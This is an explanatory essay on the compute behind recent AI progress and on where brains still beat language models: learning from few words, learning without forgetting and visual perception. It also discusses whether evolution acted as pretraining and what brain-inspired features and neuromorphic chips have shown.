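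Even if training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, other uses of hardware, such as reinforcement learning, may have contributed. Suppose a laboratory first uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total, so the laboratory can make it almost at once. A second tenfold increase roughly doubles the total. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. This is why *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on compute. By October 2026 that hadn't happened at Anthropic, where METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

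Long reasoning uses compute after training. A model does about 2 FLOP per active weight for each piece of text it produces. With 100 billion active weights, a short answer of 500 pieces takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one that follows 50,000 pieces of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. A company that provides a billion of the longer answers each day uses 10²⁵ FLOP a day and reaches 10²⁶ in ten days, the limit that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under in training. Counts of training compute leave out the compute used for reasoning, but the higher test scores of reasoning models depend on it.

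Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of its final training run, the experiments use ten times as much compute as the final run. An analyst who looked only at the small amount of compute used to train the released model would credit the improvement to software, though the laboratory could not have found it without a large supply of chips. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

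If AI systems do part of that research, they need chips as well. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet capabilities were improving only about twice as fast. People tend to misjudge their own productivity, so the 12 may be much too high. But some gap makes sense if researchers can now write and launch an experiment in a fraction of the time but must still wait just as long for it to run.

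## Where brains still do better, what are machines missing?

Even the strongest models need far more text than a child does, learn little that lasts once they are in use, and misread pictures that people find easy. Each gap has at least four possible explanations. Brains may have a mechanism that artificial networks leave out, or a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. Models may be learning from the wrong data because they have no body to gather better data. Or the chips may be poorly suited to the job.

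### Learning from fewer words

A thirteen-year-old may have heard only about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 110,000 times as many words as the child heard. Developers of newer frontier models seldom publish the number of training tokens.

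The ratio exaggerates how much text a machine needs to learn a language, because Llama 3 was also learning chemistry, law and programming. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, gives a fairer comparison. Entrants can train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the larger English collection includes conversations with children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

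One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 89%. As of 6 May 2026, the best English score on that year's leaderboard was 80.75%, from an entry in the 100-million-word track, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

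In 2026 the organisers also added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. The model in Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led that track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above the baseline. They achieved this gain by packing the text more efficiently, summarising it, and translating the English into Dutch and Chinese. If a large language model wrote the summaries and translations, some of the gain came indirectly from the trillions of words that model was trained on.

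Ordinary networks can therefore learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Wilcox et al. (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the first competition. Other abilities lag behind. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the baseline model scored 72% on BLiMP but only 28% on a test of tracking things as a text describes changes to them.

Children get more than words, which might explain the rest. LeCun has pointed out how much they see. If a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes by sight. Llama 3's training text, at four bytes per token, came to about half that. But children born blind also become fluent speakers, often with only a modest delay, so sight can't be essential. Pictures haven't helped much in BabyLM so far either.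 *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text had beaten the baselines.

Training models through conversation has given mixed results. The model in *Dialogue Is Not Enough* was trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning, and its best version scored 56% on BLiMP, well below the baseline. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) had more success with a small model that wrote stories and a larger one that scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary text prediction. But the larger model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, had itself learned from trillions of tokens. Parents are also experienced teachers, but they learned to talk from the far smaller number of words a child hears.

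Hardware might also explain part of the gap. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of twelve, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 100 million words it has heard. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, took about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per word. The brain may do a thousand times as much computation per word, although most of it is used for things other than language.

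As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, BabyLM limits words but not FLOP, so entrants can use more compute to make up for limited text. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far this can go in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used larger models, repeated the text many times, discouraged large weights and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that with enough compute, this recipe would match the standard one on about a fifth of the text. A fivefold saving is still tiny compared with a factor of 110,000. Better data or a better algorithm has to account for much of that factor, unless most of it comes from the extra things a large model learns.

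### Learning without losing old skills

Learning Spanish doesn't make a person forget how to drive, but training a neural network on something new often makes it worse at what it could already do. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and *DYNA* (2026) notes that it also affects large language models.

Even a network with only two weights can forget an old example when it learns a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gives 4 for the old example. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both examples, so the network had enough capacity, but training on the new example alone could not change w₂.

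One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Another, elastic weight consolidation, makes important weights harder to change by minimising

new error + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance to that task, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced this method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), partly inspired by evidence that brains protect the synapses that store a skill. A single network learned ten Atari games in turn far better with it than without it, though not as well as ten separate networks. Replay also has a counterpart in the brain, since the hippocampus repeats patterns of recent activity during sleep. Both mechanisms were easy to write as software, and neither has fully solved the problem.

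Most AI services avoid forgetting by not changing the model's weights after release. The model instead relies on its context window, the text it can take in at once, and on notes stored elsewhere. *DYNA* stores new facts in an external network of linked entries, so adding them doesn't damage the model's old skills. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using it, but reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up irrelevant notes.

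Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that notes can't replace learning. He imagines a model trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not use them to make further progress, because each idea depends on others, as understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrices. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each can build only on the ones below, so it can take only a limited number of such steps in one pass. It can write notes, but it has to interpret them with the same unchanged weights. A student's brain changes as she studies, so the same page is easier to understand a month later.

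Others in the discussion reply that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and start its next pass from there. Byrnes answers that the textbook already contained good explanations. Nobody had run his experiment when he wrote, and its result would be a much better guide than either side's intuitions. The proofs that AI models found later in 2026 make it harder to argue that models can only repeat familiar ideas, but those proofs don't show whether a model can absorb an entire field it has never seen.

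There are also ways to change the weights quickly. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as open-ended learning, by which he means years of new knowledge building on earlier knowledge. But he expects that open-ended learning will also come from a program running on existing kinds of machine.

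Hardware still makes it harder for a model to learn separately from each user. Developers save time by fetching each weight once for many users, and they would lose most of that saving if every user needed different weights. Small sets of weight changes, like Sakana's, would preserve more of it. Brains don't have this problem because each one serves a single person.

### Seeing what is in a picture

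In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a group and across repeated tries.

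Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which makes sense if the model had missed the relevant detail, such as steam rising from a mug, before it began reasoning.

The 73% doesn't mean that most mistakes models make in everyday use are visual. Kelly and colleagues chose the starting question for each group partly because at least one of five models had got it wrong and the failure would look absurd. The share also depends on how many of the questions use pictures.

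Other tests also show that perception is a weak point, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models had consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions chosen to be easy for people. *StateSight* (2026) found that the most common cause of models' mistakes on spatial puzzles was misreading the picture or wrongly reconstructing what it showed.

The widest gap is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose 85 questions require looking at a picture repeatedly, for instance to count separate regions or trace a path. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered 9 questions correctly (about 11%), and Claude Fable 5 answered 3 (about 4%). Three people are a small sample, and both models now have successors, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large gap.

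People move their eyes several times a second and decide where to look next from what they have just seen. Many models instead turn the whole picture into a fixed set of numbers before they start to reason. This suggests they lack a mechanism that software can provide. A program can zoom in on part of an image and process it again, though learning where to look may be harder.

The training data could also be the cause. A caption might mention mugs on a table but rarely how many are steaming, so a model can match pictures to captions well without detecting such details. A toddler gets immediate feedback when she reaches for the wrong mug.

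Finer detail also takes more compute. If a Transformer divides a picture into square patches and compares every patch with every other, doubling the resolution in both directions gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. But resolution is probably not the whole problem, because it should also make models bad at judging distances, and some are better at it than people.

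In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2%. On questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. People also tended to answer as though nothing had moved when something had. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so the margins are rough. Still, the results make it unlikely that good spatial vision requires something only brains have.

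### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks the gaps in learning all arise because language models use the wrong kind of learning algorithm. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex starts out with more or less random connections and runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere.

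People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution never selected them for building rockets. So some algorithm must be able to learn such things, but neuroscientists haven't found it. They have proposed dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but the theories conflict, and the ones people have turned into programs do very little. Byrnes guesses that someone will find the algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

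There is decent evidence that the cortex is flexible. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to detect light. But regions of cortex differ in their cells and connections, and none works alone. Networks that can learn to see or to hear are also common in AI, where Transformers handle text, sound and images.

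The argument is weaker when it moves from "the cortex has an algorithm we can't write down" to "language models lack it". Nobody can fully describe the algorithms inside a trained language model either, so the two could have more in common than anyone realises. One of Byrnes's critics suggests that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, and that models lack the older structures beneath the cortex, which handle motivation and reward. Another points out that several newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which could mean the algorithm no longer limits progress. Byrnes's side can reply that all these designs learn in the same way, mostly by predicting human text, and so share the same limits.

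Byrnes argues that people do more than imitate, citing deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language without having one to copy. A model trained on no grammatical text would hardly produce grammar. But the children also had one another to talk to and a reason to talk. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel gave simple artificial networks both, by having them control agents that had to cooperate in a simulated world. The agents developed a small code in which they combined symbols to express new meanings. The code was far from a human language, but it shows that the situation in which a network learns can matter as much as its learning algorithm, which is a point in favour of the explanation from data and experience.

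### Did evolution do the brain's pretraining?

A common objection to comparisons between children and models is that children don't start from nothing. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's cars have logged millions. But the teenager has already had sixteen years of seeing and moving, and the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years before that. Perhaps evolution was the equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is only a little fine-tuning.

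Whatever evolution passes on has to fit mostly in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes.

A cell has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. The limit is generous because the genome also specifies the liver and the skin, and much of it has no known function.

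| Store | Size | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.78 gigabytes | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 bytes per weight | 16 gigabytes | 21 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 byte per weight | 671 gigabytes | 870 times |
| The brain's synapses, 1 byte each | 100,000 gigabytes | 130,000 times |

The genome also can't list the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the genome could specify at most 170 million connections, fewer than two in every million. So evolution can't have stored learned knowledge the way pretraining stores it in a large model's weights.

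The genome's storage capacity alone can't rule out a useful head start, because evolution could have stored some knowledge in compressed form. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider builds a web without lessons. Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues imitated this compression in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) by training a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. This compressed the weights about a hundredfold or more, and the larger network could recognise images fairly well before any training of its own. These were small networks doing simple tasks, and nobody knows how well the method would work for larger networks or harder tasks.

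The genome also has plenty of room for a learning algorithm. A complete program for training a language model can fit in a few thousand lines, or a few million bits. *35 Thoughts* estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution optimised, far more than engineers have made in designing a language model. Evolution is therefore more like designing a model and its training program than like pretraining. This supports Byrnes's view, because whatever evolution found could fit on an old memory stick, although a cell is needed to read it. But people may not find it quickly, since evolution searched across countless animals.

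Humans and chimpanzees have very similar genomes, yet only humans do science. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the essential algorithm is fairly simple. But a human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so evolution may have improved an existing method partly by giving it more hardware.

Researchers can test how much a head start helps by giving one to a machine. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Michael Hu, Jackson Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with a billion weights on artificial languages that have rules for nesting, like brackets inside brackets. The model then needed about a third less English to reach the same loss. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) applied the idea to BabyLM with other kinds of structured data. The one-third reduction suggests that innate structure helps, but a model would need a far better head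 start to learn from as little language as a child does.

### Adding brain features to machines

The most direct way to find out whether a feature of the brain matters is to add it to a network and see if the network improves. If it does, and the network runs on an ordinary chip, the result supports both the claim that machines were missing something and the claim that AI progress is a matter of software. The case for a new kind of device would be supported only if the device did something that ordinary chips could not practically do.

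In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi (2025) added a layer of artificial dendrites to neural networks. Each dendrite is a branch that receives only a few inputs and feeds a single cell body, so the layer needs fewer weights. For example, 512 ordinary units that each receive all 784 pixels of a small image need about 401,000 weights, whereas 512 branches that each receive 16 pixels need about 8,000. The dendritic networks classified small images, such as handwritten characters and items of clothing, at least as well as ordinary fully connected networks with far more weights, and were less prone to memorising their training examples.

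This is a clear improvement over a weak baseline. Convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors across an image, also use few weights and have outperformed fully connected networks on such tasks for decades. Some of the benefit probably comes from having fewer connections, which engineers can achieve without modeling dendrites. The networks tested were also tiny, and the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers showed how much an advantage can change with scale.

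For astrocytes, the evidence is mostly mathematical. Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov modelled a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (2025). In the classic version, N neurons can store about 0.14N random patterns. More powerful versions exist, but in the known biologically plausible ones, the number of memories per neuron stays constant as the network grows. In the new model, the astrocyte's branches at different synapses also influence one another, and the number of memories per neuron rises as the network grows.

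Much of this capacity comes from having more places to store numbers. A thousand fully connected neurons have about a million synapses, and a million synapses form about 10¹² ordered pairs. Nobody has shown that real astrocytes store memories in this way. One limiting case of the model is equivalent to a Transformer, so if the theory is right, astrocytes may help brains do something that AI already does by other means.

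Spiking networks have reached a much larger scale. In the *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025), Yuqi Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights that can represent their activity as spikes. The smaller one kept roughly 90% of the performance of Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary Transformer it was based on. Given an input of 4 million tokens, it started to answer in less than a hundredth of the time Qwen2.5-7B took.

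But that speed comes mainly from a method that uses less computation to look back through long texts, and the method doesn't require spikes. The team also started with Qwen's trained weights and added only about 150 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the number already used to train Qwen. The project therefore shows that a large model can still work after being converted to spikes, but not that spikes help a model learn from less data.

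Spikes may be more useful on chips built for them. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as Transformers on a small graphics chip, with half the energy. The model is about a thousandth the size of the largest Llama 3. It can also run on a graphics chip, so the gain is in speed and energy use rather than ability.

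A second experiment on the same chip deals with forgetting. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Elvin Hajizada and colleagues (2025) built a spiking network that learns to recognise new household objects from a few examples. It adds units for new objects and makes established ones harder to change. It was about as accurate as methods that replay old examples, without storing any, and it learned 70 times faster than the best alternative running on a small graphics chip. However, the network only had to sort features that an ordinary pretrained network had already extracted from the images, so the experiment didn't test the harder problem of learning new features without damaging old ones.
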